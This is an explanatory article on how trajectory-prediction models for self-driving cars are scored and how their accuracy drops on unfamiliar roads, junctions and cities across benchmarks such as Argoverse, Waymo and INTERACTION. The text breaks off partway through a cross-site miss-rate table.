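# How motion forecasters for self-driving vehicles perform on unfamiliar roads, and what map information changes

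## What a motion forecaster does and how its errors are scored

A motion forecaster, also called a trajectory predictor, is the software in a self-driving vehicle that predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Engineers train this machine-learning model on many thousands of short recordings of real traffic. It learns to continue each road user's path using their recent movement, the movement of others nearby and usually a map. When the vehicle moves to a new city, it encounters road layouts that were not in the training recordings, and the forecaster's error typically rises. The choice of score partly determines how large that rise looks and how much of it a good map seems to remove.

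In a modular driving system, the forecaster sits between perception, which turns camera, lidar and radar signals into tracked objects, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's own path. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), the planner uses the predicted paths to rule out any route for the vehicle that could end in a collision. Companies differ in how they separate these steps. Waymo keeps the modules separate so that it can test each one alone, Aurora detects objects and forecasts their paths in one step, and Tesla runs an end-to-end model on camera images.

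If an oncoming car is about to turn left across the self-driving vehicle's lane but the forecaster predicts that it will go straight, the planner treats the car's path as free. Predicting a turn that never happens makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) warn in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* that a loss of accuracy in unseen traffic scenes carries over into the later modules and can end in severe accidents.

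A forecaster's errors also come from its input, because perception is never exact. Most research datasets hide this because their makers clean the recorded tracks afterwards, so published scores usually reflect more accurate input than a vehicle would have on the road. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) added realistic noise to the input of DeMo++, a leading forecaster. Objects within sensor range were given a small error that grew with distance, and objects known only by radio from other vehicles were given a larger position error. When the radio reports' error had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the final error of the best of six predicted paths rose from 1.12 m to 1.48 m. When the standard deviation was 2 m, the final error reached 3.29 m.

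### The task

The unit of work is a scene, one short recording with a road layout and the tracks of the road users on it. A track lists position, speed and heading, usually ten times a second. The forecaster receives the first part of the tracks and the map, and must return K possible futures for a chosen road user, each with a probability:

$$f(\text{past tracks},\ \text{map}) = \{(\hat{x}_1, p_1), \dots, (\hat{x}_K, p_K)\}, \qquad p_1 + \dots + p_K = 1$$

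Here $\hat{x}_k$ is a whole path, a list of future positions. K is typically six. The forecaster predicts several paths because the same past can lead to different futures. For example, a car in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left may do either, and its past track may not show which.

Two datasets set the usual durations for a forecaster's input and prediction. In the motion forecasting dataset from *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), the model receives 5 seconds of past motion and predicts the next 6. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, it receives about 1 second and predicts the next 8. A car at 50 km/h covers 83 m in 6 seconds and 111 m in 8, so a forecast often extends past the next junction. Training needs no human-labelled answers, since the rest of the recording shows what each road user did.

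### How a map enters the model

The map is normally a high-definition (HD) map, which records lane centre lines, borders, crossings and the links between lanes to well under a metre. Early neural forecasters drew it as an image of the road from above, with a colour for each kind of feature, and processed the image with a convolutional network, the standard tool for image recognition. In a typical version for the first Argoverse dataset, 400 by 400 pixels covered 130 m, and a stack of 20 such images showed the last 2 seconds of traffic. Drawing the map loses information, as *Vectorized Representation Dreamer (VRD)* (2024) notes, and much of the image contains nothing useful. A convolutional network also combines neighbouring pixels first, so it has difficulty connecting a car with a lane on the far side of a junction.

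*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaced the picture with a list of vectors, which are short, straight segments with a direction. Every lane border, crosswalk and track becomes a polyline, a chain of these vectors. Each vector holds its start and end coordinates, attributes such as a speed limit or a time stamp, and the number of the polyline it belongs to. All coordinates are relative to the last observed position of the car whose future the model must predict. In the first stage, a small neural network processes every vector in a polyline, takes the maximum of each feature over the whole polyline and appends those maxima to every vector. After three rounds, a final maximum leaves one set of features per polyline. The second stage applies attention, in which each polyline collects information from all the others, weighted by learned relevance. The features for the car's track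 can therefore include information about the lane it is about to enter, however far apart the two are in the input. A final small network turns the result into future positions.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the map helped their model, VectorNet. On the first Argoverse dataset, with a single predicted path, the error after 3 seconds was 5.24 m when the model used only the car's own track and 3.94 m when it also used the map. Adding other road users' tracks and also training the network to reconstruct hidden polylines reduced the error to 3.67 m. The best image-based model reached 4.49 m. But on the group's in-house recordings, the image-based model matched VectorNet at 1.00 m. Those recordings kept the natural mix of traffic, with many cars standing still, whereas Argoverse contains cases selected for being interesting. How a model represents the map matters most where driving is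 hard to predict, and an average over ordinary traffic can hide the difference.

A lane graph adds explicit links to the geometry. Each lane segment is a node, and the connections show which segments follow it. Both formats can represent any road layout. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) notes that straight roads, merges, intersections and roundabouts all fit one vector scheme without a template for each. A model can therefore process a roundabout that was not in its training data, though it may still predict badly there.

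Most current forecasters are transformers, networks that consist largely of attention layers. One family, which includes QCNet and DeMo, encodes the scene and then uses a set of learned queries to produce one candidate path each, which later layers refine. DeMo++, a successor of DeMo, has separate attention modules for how road users influence each other and how lanes influence road users. Another family, which includes DONUT and *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026), borrows from language models and predicts the path one piece at a time. MoCAR compresses 1.5 seconds of motion into a code of 24 numbers, predicts the next code, converts it back into a stretch of path, and looks up the lanes and road users around the new end point before it continues. Four codes cover the 6 seconds to be predicted in Argoverse 2. *PanguMotion* (2026) even reuses a block from a pretrained language model.

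Fresh lookups along the way should help most in turns, where the relevant lanes change quickly. Xu and colleagues tested this on 3,007 cases in which the road user's heading changed by at least 45 degrees. In these cases, the final error for the best of six paths was 1.99 m with MoCAR and 2.37 m with QCNet. In the remaining cases, it was 1.07 m and 1.10 m. The gap between turns and other cases is smaller with MoCAR, the newer design, but its error is still nearly twice as large in turns.

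### The scores

Let $y_t$ be the true position at step t, $\hat{x}_{k,t}$ the position on predicted path k, and T the last step. Two scores measure distance in metres:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \hat{x}_{k,t} \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert y_T - \hat{x}_{k,T} \rVert$$

Minimum average displacement error (minADE) averages the error over the whole path, and minimum final displacement error (minFDE) measures it only at the end point. Both use only the predicted path with the lowest error. The subscript gives the number of paths considered, so minFDE₆ uses the best of six, while minFDE₁ uses only the path with the highest probability. The definition of minADE here follows *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which gave it for the Waymo dataset. Salehi and colleagues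 instead report the average error of the path with the nearest end point, which can only be equal or larger, so minADE values from different papers are not always exactly comparable.

The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends inside a window W around the true end point. Over N cases:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{no } \hat{x}_{n,k,T} \text{ lies in } W(y_{n,T})\right]$$

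The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For Argoverse 2, the window is a circle with a radius of 2 m. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the road user's true heading, with separate limits for sideways and lengthwise error. The rectangle grows with speed and with the length of the forecast. The circle limits only the distance from the true position, so it does not distinguish between a forecast that puts a car in the wrong lane and one that puts it slightly too far along the correct lane.

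Brier-minFDE, the main score for Argoverse 2, brings in the probabilities:

$$\text{brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1 - p)^2$$

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the closest path. Some papers describe the score incorrectly. *TENET* (2022) describes the penalty as a multiplication, which cannot be right, because multiplying by a factor that is never above 1 can't raise the score, and published brier scores are higher than the minFDE they start from. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes p to be the highest probability among all paths, which would improve a model's score even when it gave a high probability to the wrong path.

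Off-road rate needs no true future at all, only the predictions and the drivable area D of each scene:

$$\text{off-road rate} = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{x}_{n,k,t} \text{ lies outside } D_n \text{ for some } t\right]$$

The off-road rate measures how often predicted paths leave the road. A path can stay on the road and still take the wrong exit, so a low rate is only weak evidence of accuracy.

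Suppose a model predicts two paths for a car. One has probability 0.3 and ends 1.2 m from the true end point; the other has probability 0.7 and ends 4.0 m away. The minFDE is 1.2 m, and the prediction counts as a hit if the threshold is 2 m, even though the path rated more likely misses by more than the width of a typical lane. The brier-minFDE adds a penalty based on the closer path's probability, which gives 1.2 + (1 − 0.3)² = 1.69. If the probabilities were swapped, it would be 1.29, so ranking the paths wrongly adds 0.4. The penalty can never exceed 1, whereas the distance has no upper limit.

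Real forecasters show the same pattern. The following single-model results on the Argoverse 2 test set come from Xu and colleagues. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | minFDE₁ (m) | Miss rate, six paths | minFDE₆ (m) | brier-minFDE₆ | Probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 4.30 | 0.16 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| DeMo | 3.74 | 0.13 | 1.17 | 1.84 | 0.67 |
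| DONUT | 4.06 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| MoCAR | 4.08 | 0.13 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0.66 |

A model that gave each of its six paths the same probability would receive a penalty of (5/6)², or 0.69. These four do only slightly better. This may be partly harmless, because paths that end close together split the probability of what is really one future. But the most likely path is also far less accurate than the best one. For DeMo++ on clean data, Salehi and colleagues report a minFDE of 3.70 m for the most likely path and 1.12 m for the best of six, with miss rates of 0.55 and 0.12. The lower figure in each pair depends on choosing the best path after the true one is known, which a planner cannot do.

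Ettinger and colleagues showed that minADE keeps falling as a model predicts more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigns to them. For this reason, Waymo's motion prediction challenge ranks entries by soft mAP (soft mean average precision) instead. This score measures how well a model's confidence separates paths that land in the window from those that do not, averaged over kinds of movement such as straight driving and left turns.

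Distance scores favour a cluster of paths around the most likely outcome, while window scores favour paths spread over many outcomes. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, demonstrated this conflict by choosing six paths from one trained model's output in two ways. The paths chosen for coverage scored 0.50 on soft mAP and 1.33 m on minFDE, while those chosen for distance scored 0.16 and 1.03 m. The model was the same in both cases, so a difference of that size between two forecasters may come only from how their paths were chosen.

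None of these scores measures what the vehicle does next. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, point out that two forecasts with equal error can lead to very different plans. For example, a half-metre error matters if it is towards the vehicle's own lane but may not if it is away from it. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, add that a better forecasting score does not necessarily improve the driving system as a whole. Displacement error is still the field's standard measure, and most of the evidence about unfamiliar roads uses it.

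### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Test data are in-distribution if they resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. Wilson and colleagues divided the Argoverse 2 scenes at random into training, validation and test sets, all from the same six American cities. The scores in the table are therefore in-distribution scores, which measure how well a forecaster predicts motion in new scenes from the cities it was trained on.

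Data can become unfamiliar in two ways. Write x for what the model receives, the past tracks and the map, and y for what the road users then do. The probability of meeting a given case is

$$P(x, y) = P(x) \cdot P(y \mid x)$$

P(x) changes when the inputs change, for example through sharper bends, more lanes or denser traffic. If people drive differently given the same inputs, because of other habits or rules, P(y | x) changes. Wang and colleagues give examples of both among the new conditions a self-driving car will face, from unfamiliar road geometry to new regulations. Lu and colleagues designed their experiment around changes in P(x). They trained a model at one site, tested it at others, and assumed that driving behaviour was highly similar at all of them, which is a strong assumption because the sites are in China, Germany and the United States.

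Left-hand traffic is a good test case because it can count as either kind of change. To a forecaster trained on American data, London inputs are unfamiliar because cars keep to the left and circle roundabouts clockwise. If the map gives the direction of every lane, the forecaster can still use the pattern that cars follow their lane's direction, so the change lies in P(x). Mirroring the scene left to right would make most of it resemble American traffic.

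If the map shows only the centre line of each road, the same input can lead to different paths. When a car turns from a lane wide enough for one vehicle onto a two-way road, the track and the map could be identical in the United States and Britain, but the American driver ends up on the right of the centre line and the British driver on the left. P(y | x) therefore differs between the two countries, and no quantity of American recordings could have taught the model where the British driver would go. Mirroring does not remove every difference in the rules either, because most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a stop, while Britain forbids the corresponding left turn.

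Whether a shift concerns inputs or behaviour thus depends partly on what the input contains. The two kinds of shift have different remedies. Training on more varied roads, or describing roads in a way that makes new ones resemble old ones, can help with unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar behaviour calls for recordings from the new place or an extra input that indicates which rules apply. A test in a foreign city usually involves both shifts, and the rise in minFDE alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

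## What counts as a new road scene, and what the benchmarks test

A test on "unseen scenes" may use a junction from the training data, recorded an hour later, or a city on another continent. Only the new city tests how well the forecaster works on unfamiliar roads. Interpreting a rise in error therefore requires knowing which roads, cities and recording methods the training data included.

### Five grades of novelty

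| Grade | What the training data contain | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| New recording | The same stretch of road | The time and the traffic |
| New road | Other streets in the same city | The exact layout |
| New topology | Roads whose lanes connect in other ways | The pattern of connections, as in a first roundabout |
| New city | Other cities | The streets, the mix of traffic and local habits |
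| New dataset | Recordings by another organisation | The sensors, map conventions and choice of scenes |

To separate new recordings from new roads, one needs a rule for when two scenes share a road. Ettinger and colleagues used a method that can supply one when they measured how much road the Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers. They divided the ground into 25 m cells and counted the cells that their recording vehicles had driven through. With the same kind of grid, let C(s) be the road cells in test scene s, and C_train the road cells in all the training scenes:

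$$\text{road overlap}(s) = \frac{|C(s) \cap C_{\text{train}}|}{|C(s)|}$$

An overlap of 1 means a new recording on a known road, and an overlap of 0 means a new road. The overlap is between 0 and 1 when, for example, a car turns off a known street into a side street that no training vehicle entered.

Two roads have the same topology if a one-to-one matching between their lanes preserves every connection. By this definition, adding one turning lane creates a new topology, so experimenters usually compare broad types of road instead. *CILF* (2023) distinguishes tests within one type (intersections, highway ramps or roundabouts), tests across types, and tests on another dataset.

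These grades of novelty can occur separately or together. A driver may meet their first roundabout in a city they know, or visit a new city where every crossing is of a familiar kind. City and dataset can also change independently. Miami and Pittsburgh appear in both Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2, so a model trained on the first and tested on the second may face a new dataset but a city already in its training data. A test can therefore involve several grades at once, and a label such as "out-of-distribution" does not identify which ones.

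Traffic can be unfamiliar even on a known road. *INT2 Interactive Trajectory Prediction at Intersections* (Yan, 2023) treats rush-hour recordings and other recordings of the same intersection as separate domains. If a model is trained only on quiet hours, its training data would include the intersection's layout but few of the queues and tight gaps that form there during the evening rush hour.

Datasets differ in how they record roads and road users, as well as in the roads and drivers themselves. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) reconciles several of these recording differences to test models trained on Argoverse 2 with Waymo data, and the reverse. Argoverse 2 gives the borders of every lane and marks which lanes are inside a junction, while Waymo doesn't mark junction lanes or give their borders. Each Argoverse 2 scene has one main road user, always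 with a complete track, while a Waymo scene has up to eight, whose tracks may have gaps and who may include the recording vehicle. Yao and colleagues removed the map features that only one dataset had, chose one fully observed road user per scene and gave every model the same length of input. Without such steps, a missing input could make a model fail on a road it would otherwise handle.

### INTERACTION and the INTERPRET challenge

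The INTERACTION dataset covers traffic at a few difficult places, filmed from drones and, at some sites, from fixed cameras. Ettinger and colleagues note that its makers chose the sites and times of day by hand to capture road users who have to react to each other. The sites include highway ramps where cars merge, roundabouts with yield or stop signs, and intersections with traffic lights or stop signs. *CogDrive* (2025) lists three countries, China, Germany and the United States, while Ettinger and colleagues count four countries and six cities.

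An overhead camera can follow a car through a whole junction, whereas a car's own sensors lose track of vehicles that pass behind others. The average track in INTERACTION, which was filmed from overhead, lasts 19.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds in Argoverse 1 and 7 seconds in the Waymo dataset. But INTERACTION covers only about 2 km of road and 16.5 hours of traffic.

Each site has an HD map made of lanelets, which are short pieces of lane with a left and a right border. The map also records how the lanelets connect and which traffic rules apply to them. The number of sites depends on the dataset version and on which sites are selected. The researchers who built ReCoG, the forecaster that won the INTERPRET challenge, used ten sites in 2020 and had maps for eleven in 2021. *CogDrive* counts 18. Results "on INTERACTION" therefore don't always refer to the same roads.

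The sites are few and clearly separate, so an experimenter can easily withhold some of them from training. The INTERPRET challenge, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, did this in its generalizability track. The forecaster has to predict traffic at new sites, and its only information about each layout is the map supplied with the test scene. In the regular track, the test recordings come from the same sites as the training data. The sites in the generalizability track are all new roads, and some may also have a new topology or lie in a new city.

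The remaining track concerns the consequences of an error. In the talk *INTERPRET*, Zhan, one of the organisers, describes it as a test of "fatality", both in open loop and in closed loop. An open-loop test compares the forecast with what the recorded cars did, and the forecast doesn't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, a simulated vehicle acts on the forecast and changes what happens next, so a small error can end in a collision and a large one may do no harm. The competition listing *INTERPRET*, by Zhan, Sun and colleagues, gives different examples of tracks, namely a regular track, a fatality-aware track and one for data efficiency.

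*ReCoG* (Mo, Xing and Lv, 2020) gives the most detailed results, comparing its model with two simpler versions of it. Each model predicted a single path over 3 seconds from 1 second of past motion, so the average error (ADE) and final error (FDE) below are the one-path versions of minADE and minFDE.

| Model | Input | Validation ADE / FDE (m) | Hidden test ADE / FDE (m) | Rise in FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
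| R | The car's own track | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.45 / 1.47 | 63% |
| GR | Also nearby vehicles | 0.21 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 1.17 | 63% |
| ReCoG | Also an image of the map | 0.19 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 1.26 | 94% |

On the validation data, which came from the same ten sites as the training data, ReCoG with the map was the most accurate model. On the hidden test set, its final error nearly doubled, and the version without a map was more accurate. It looks as if ReCoG memorised the training sites and was then tested on new ones.

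A second result makes that reading doubtful. Mo and colleagues cut the INTERACTION recordings into shorter segments with smaller gaps between them, which produced many more training examples, and trained a larger network on them. Fine-tuned versions of this network won the challenge with an average error of 0.19 m and a final error of 0.64 m, slightly below the first network's error on the validation data. The extra examples added no new roads, so they probably would not have helped much if unfamiliar roads had caused most of the error. More probably, the first network had overfitted to particular recordings, and the hidden test set resembled the training sites.

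The gap between the two tracks would be a model's error on the generalizability track minus its error on the regular track. Mo and colleagues report one set of test scores, without naming the track or giving a separate score for new sites. ReCoG's win therefore doesn't show how much worse a strong model's predictions are at a site it has never seen.

Even a pair of scores would not isolate the cost of novelty, because some sites are harder than others. Among the ten familiar sites, ReCoG's final error after 5 seconds ranged from 1.16 m at a highway ramp to 4.34 m at a roundabout. At another roundabout it was only 2.04 m. If the organisers happened to choose difficult new sites, the generalizability score would be worse even for a model that had trained on them. A fair measure holds the test recordings fixed and changes only the training data:

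$$\text{cost of a new site} = E_{\text{site left out}} - E_{\text{site included}}$$

Both errors E are measured on the same test recordings, one for a model that never trained at the site and one for a model that did. Both models should also have the same number of training examples, or the comparison will include the effect of less data.

Leave-one-out testing measures the first of the two errors. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) applies it to rounD, a dataset of three roundabouts. Each roundabout is used once to test a model trained on the other two, and the model must predict whether and how a waiting car will enter. The test road is therefore new but of a familiar type. For INTERACTION and two other datasets, the paper uses the splits provided with the data, so results within one paper can differ in how new the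 test roads are.

At the other extreme, Mo, Xing and Lv (2021), in *Heterogeneous Edge-Enhanced Graph Attention Network For Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, trained and tested versions of their HEAT model at a single American roundabout. The final error after 8 seconds was 8.84 m without the map and 8.56 m with it. Every training and test example had the same map, so the small gain doesn't show that the model could use the map of another roundabout. It may have learned only where cars usually go at this one.

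### Argoverse and Waymo

The larger benchmarks use recordings from vehicles driving through cities. Whether their test roads are new depends on how their makers divided the recordings. The figures below for cities, road length and hours are from a comparison by Wilson and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Cities | Road (km) | Hours | Hours per km | Novelty in the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
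| INTERACTION | 6 | 2 | 16.5 | 8.3 | New recordings; new roads in the generalizability track |
| Argoverse 1 | 2 | 290 | 320 | 1.1 | New roads in known cities (validation set) |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 | 2,220 | 763 | 0.3 | Almost entirely new recordings |
| Waymo Open Motion | 6 | 1,750 | 574 | 0.3 | Probably new recordings for the most part |

The number of hours in a dataset is a poor guide to the variety of its roads. The Lyft Level 5 dataset contains 1,118 hours, far more than Argoverse 2, but Lyft's vehicles collected them all on one 10 km stretch of road.

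The 205,942 training sequences and 39,472 validation sequences in Argoverse 1 do not overlap geographically, according to *SSL-Interactions* (2024), although all of them come from Miami and Pittsburgh. A validation score therefore measures how well a forecaster predicts motion on new streets in the cities it was trained on.

The random split of Argoverse 2, by contrast, mixes streets as well as cities (Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C.). If n scenarios lie on one stretch of road and one of them is in the test set, each of the others has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The probability that the model never trained on that stretch is then

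$$P(\text{new road}) = 0.2^{\,n-1}$$

The chance that a scene is on a new road is 20% for a stretch with two scenarios, 4% with three and 0.16% with five. Argoverse 2 has 250,000 scenarios on 2,220 km of road, an average of 11 per 100 m. They are unevenly spread because Wilson and colleagues selected crowded and unusual scenes, many of which must be at busy junctions. Only scenes on rarely recorded streets have much chance of being on a new road, and scenes at the difficult junctions that the dataset was meant to capture have the least.

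A random split can also put successive recordings from one drive in both the training and test sets. The recordings do not overlap in time, but two made seconds apart may show the same queue of cars as well as the same road.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the Waymo dataset is split into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. It has about 104,000 segments of 20 seconds each on 1,750 km of road, or about six for every 100 m. If they assigned the segments at random, the same calculation applies with 0.3 in place of 0.2, and the chance of a new road on a stretch with six segments is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. The data come from six American cities, and the proportions don't suggest that any of them is reserved for testing.

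The move from Argoverse 1 to Argoverse 2 gave researchers nearly eight times as much road to train on but a weaker test of performance on new roads. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit, and that what a model learns about pedestrians in one city may not hold in another. They therefore included more cities in the training data. This probably makes forecasters better, but it also means that the standard test cannot show how they would perform in a city outside the dataset's six.

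### What a leaderboard can measure

Organisers can argue that a good score must reflect real skill because their test sets are hidden. Waymo gives entrants only the first second of each test scene and keeps the rest on its server. Its *Interaction Prediction* challenge allows three test submissions every 30 days. A team therefore can't train on the answers or test hundreds of variants and keep the one that happens to score best.

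Hiding the test answers matters. On its makers' validation data, ReCoG's first version looked like an improvement, and only the hidden test showed that the simpler model without a map was better. Teams can still tune their models to the test set somewhat, since every returned score reveals a little about it, but this is far less of a risk than publishing the answers. Argoverse's organisers received more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams over three competitions, about ten per team.

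However, hiding the answers does not make the roads unfamiliar. Yao and colleagues object that withheld test scenes still share their sensors, map format, processing, geography and selection rules with the training scenes. A model that has memorised the usual path through a particular junction can benefit when that junction appears in the test, even if the answers are hidden.

Suppose a share w of the test scenes are on new roads. The leaderboard shows the average

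$$E = (1 - w)\,E_{\text{known}} + w\,E_{\text{new}}$$

In an invented example, forecaster A has a minFDE of 1.20 m on known roads and 1.60 m on new ones, while forecaster B has 1.15 m and 2.40 m. If 2% of the test scenes are on new roads, A averages 1.21 m and B averages 1.18 m, so B ranks first although it is far worse on new roads. A ranks first only if new roads make up more than about 6% of the scenes.

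Real rankings can mislead in this way too. Yao and colleagues compared four forecasters on Argoverse 2, and a small model called EP-Q had the largest errors. Yet the average error of its most likely path did not rise when they tested it on Waymo data. *UniTraj* (2024) found that performance dropped considerably when models were tested on new datasets or cities, so a leaderboard score is not a reliable estimate of a model's accuracy there.

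For some uses, new recordings on known roads are the right test. A robotaxi service that stays within one mapped district meets the same junctions every day, so there is no harm in its forecaster learning the traffic patterns specific to them. To predict how the model will perform on its first day in another city, the company needs to test it on a city left out of the training data.

Organisers can still hide the answers in such a test. Those of Argoverse 2, for example, could release training data from five cities and keep the sixth city's data on the server. Withholding one city would give only one measurement, and Detroit might be much easier than Miami. Rotating the withheld city would give six measurements but would require training every model six times.

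## Why accuracy at intersections and roundabouts depends on the location

On a straight road, a forecaster can do well by projecting each car's current motion forward, because most cars stay in their lane. At a junction, a car may go straight, turn, stop or give way, and how often drivers do each depends on the junction. *ROSA* (2026), which proposes a speed advice system for roundabouts, notes that forecasters covering both vehicles and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians tend to do worse at roundabouts than at intersections. Zhou, Yuan and Han (2026), in *CARLA-Round*, attribute the difficulty of forecasting at roundabouts to the circular road, continuous merging and yielding, and lack of traffic lights.

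Each junction has its own curves, exits, priority rules and traffic. A forecaster trained at one junction may learn that junction's details, and its error can double or triple at another.

### Curves and exits

Suppose a car circles a roundabout at a speed v of 8 m/s (29 km/h) on a radius r of 15 m. After t seconds it has turned through an angle θ. Straight-line extrapolation puts it a distance vt ahead of its starting point, but it is really r sin θ ahead and r(1 − cos θ) to the side. The error is therefore

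$$e(t) = \sqrt{(vt - r\sin\theta)^2 + r^2(1 - \cos\theta)^2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{vt}{r}$$

After 3 s the car has turned 1.6 radians, or about 92 degrees. It is 15.0 m ahead of its starting point and 15.4 m to the side, while the extrapolated position is 24 m straight ahead. The forecast error grows from 2.1 m after 1 s to 8.3 m after 2 s and 17.9 m after 3 s.

A forecast that continues the car's curve avoids this error for as long as the car keeps circling. But if the car leaves in a straight line after 1 s, that forecast is 8.3 m off at 3 s. The car's past track gives no sign that the driver will exit until the driver starts to steer towards the exit.

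The radius matters too. After 3 s at the same speed, a car on a circle with a 30 m radius would be 9.1 m from where a 15 m radius would have taken it. A forecaster that has learned to bend every path as tightly as the ones at its training roundabout will make errors of that size at a larger one, unless it gets the curve from the map or the car's recent track.

Real forecasts are also worst where drivers turn or decide whether to go. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, examined the errors of GRIP++, a graph-based forecaster, at an intersection with traffic lights in Tianjin. Errors were larger for turning cars than for cars going straight, except in U-turns, where errors were small because drivers make them slowly. Right turns were especially hard to forecast, probably because they are tight and drivers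 take them faster, since the lights delay them less. Errors were low earlier on the approach and after the exit, but high inside the junction and just before it, where a driver may still wait or go.

### Priority rules and local traffic

At junctions without traffic lights, drivers have to work out who goes first. Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020), in *openDD*, call the roundabout the most common such junction. They filmed seven roundabouts by drone and collected 84,774 tracks. A car that reaches a roundabout can wait for a circling car to pass or enter ahead of it. *STEP* (2025) uses this choice as a test case. If the car enters at 5 m/s, after 3 s it is 15 m further on than if it had waited. The right forecast depends on the size of the gap, local habits and whether the entry has a yield sign or a stop sign.

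Adding the rule to the input does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares two versions of the forecaster QCNet at a roundabout with stop lines at its entries. In the scene tested, the car's recorded path ends before the roundabout. The version without stop-line data leaned more towards predicting a stop there, while the version with it leaned more towards predicting that the car would drive in. The difference was minor and comes from a single scene, but it illustrates how a rule that is rare in the training data may have little effect. Argoverse 2, one of the paper's two training datasets, contains only a few roundabouts.

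At the Tianjin intersection, Shao and colleagues found larger errors for cars that ran a red or yellow light.

The effect of surrounding traffic is less clear. In simulated roundabouts, Zhou and colleagues found that traffic density was the main source of difficulty for three simple forecasters. In Tianjin, however, the error hardly correlated with the number of nearby road users, their distance or how far their paths converged (the coefficients lay between −0.2 and 0.2). The car's own speed and acceleration mattered much more. Both findings may be right for their own type of junction. Traffic lights mostly determine who goes first, and dense traffic at a red light barely moves, so it is easy to predict. At a roundabout, more traffic means drivers have to make more decisions about gaps.

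How the mix of road users affects average error depends on the site. In *SCOUT*, Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo (2021) trained a map-free forecaster on inD, a set of drone recordings from four German intersections, and tested it on other recordings from the same four. The final error after 4.8 s ranged from 0.41 m at intersection C to 1.54 m at intersection A for vehicles, and from 0.84 m to 1.21 m for pedestrians. More pedestrians would therefore raise the average error at C, where they are harder to predict than vehicles, and lower it at A.

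### Memorised paths

When all the training data come from a few fixed sites, a forecaster can also score well by learning where cars usually go at each site. Suppose 70% of the cars entering a certain roundabout from the south take the second exit and 20% take the third. A model can assign those probabilities without considering the traffic. At another roundabout where the shares are reversed, it would give the most common path a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.7. For each car that took that path, the brier-minFDE penalty would be 0.64 instead of 0.09.

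A forecaster can still identify the site when every position is described relative to the car, as in VectorNet, because the pattern of lane lines around the car differs from site to site. Even without a map, the typical speeds and bends of the tracks may be enough to identify a junction.

The usual split of inD puts recordings from all four intersections into the training data. Carrasco and colleagues warn that a model can then benefit from having learned how paths are distributed at each site, and they recommend keeping one intersection entirely for testing. When they left out intersection D, the final error rose by 29%, from 0.83 m to 1.07 m. Part of the rise may be due to narrower training data, because they also set aside intersection A for validation and trained only on B and C.

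The SCOUT paper adds that its model still beat all earlier ones, which is true when the comparison uses the earlier models' average errors over four intersections. But two of those models had errors of 0.62 m and 0.80 m at intersection D after training there, so the comparison doesn't show that SCOUT predicts an unfamiliar intersection better than older models predict a familiar one.

### VectorNet at six sites

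Lu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of single sites. They trained VectorNet at one INTERACTION site at a time and tested each model at all six. ZS0 and ZS2 are the on-ramp and the main carriageway of a Chinese expressway. GL and MA are American intersections without traffic lights, FT is an American roundabout and OF is a German one. The models predicted 3 s of future motion from 1 s of observed motion.

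The paper's distance scores, minADE and minFDE, are of little use here because Lu and colleagues take the minimum over the examples in a batch, not over the paths predicted for one road user. The scores therefore reflect only the easiest cases. For example, the model trained at GL has a minFDE of 0.06 m on its home site, yet it misses the true end point in 27% of cases there. The miss rate covers every case, and a forecast counts as a miss if its end point is more than 1 m off sideways, or off lengthwise by more than a limit that rises from 1 m for slow cars to 2 m for fast ones.

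Miss rates in per cent, with each model's result on its home site in bold:

| Trained at | Training examples | ZS0 | ZS2 | GL | MA | FT | OF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZS0 (on-ramp) | 76,439 | **6** | 37 | 89 | 60 | 65 | 73 |
| ZS2 (expressway) | 45,618 | 72 | **10** | 89 | 70 | 72 | 89 |
| GL (intersection) | 127,567 | 78 | 79 | **27** | 42 | 62 | 40 |
| MA (intersection) | 48,784 | 91 | 34 | 64 | **20** | 34 | 57 |
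| FT (roundabout) | 99,964 | 55 | 28 | 53 | 39 | **21** | 43 |
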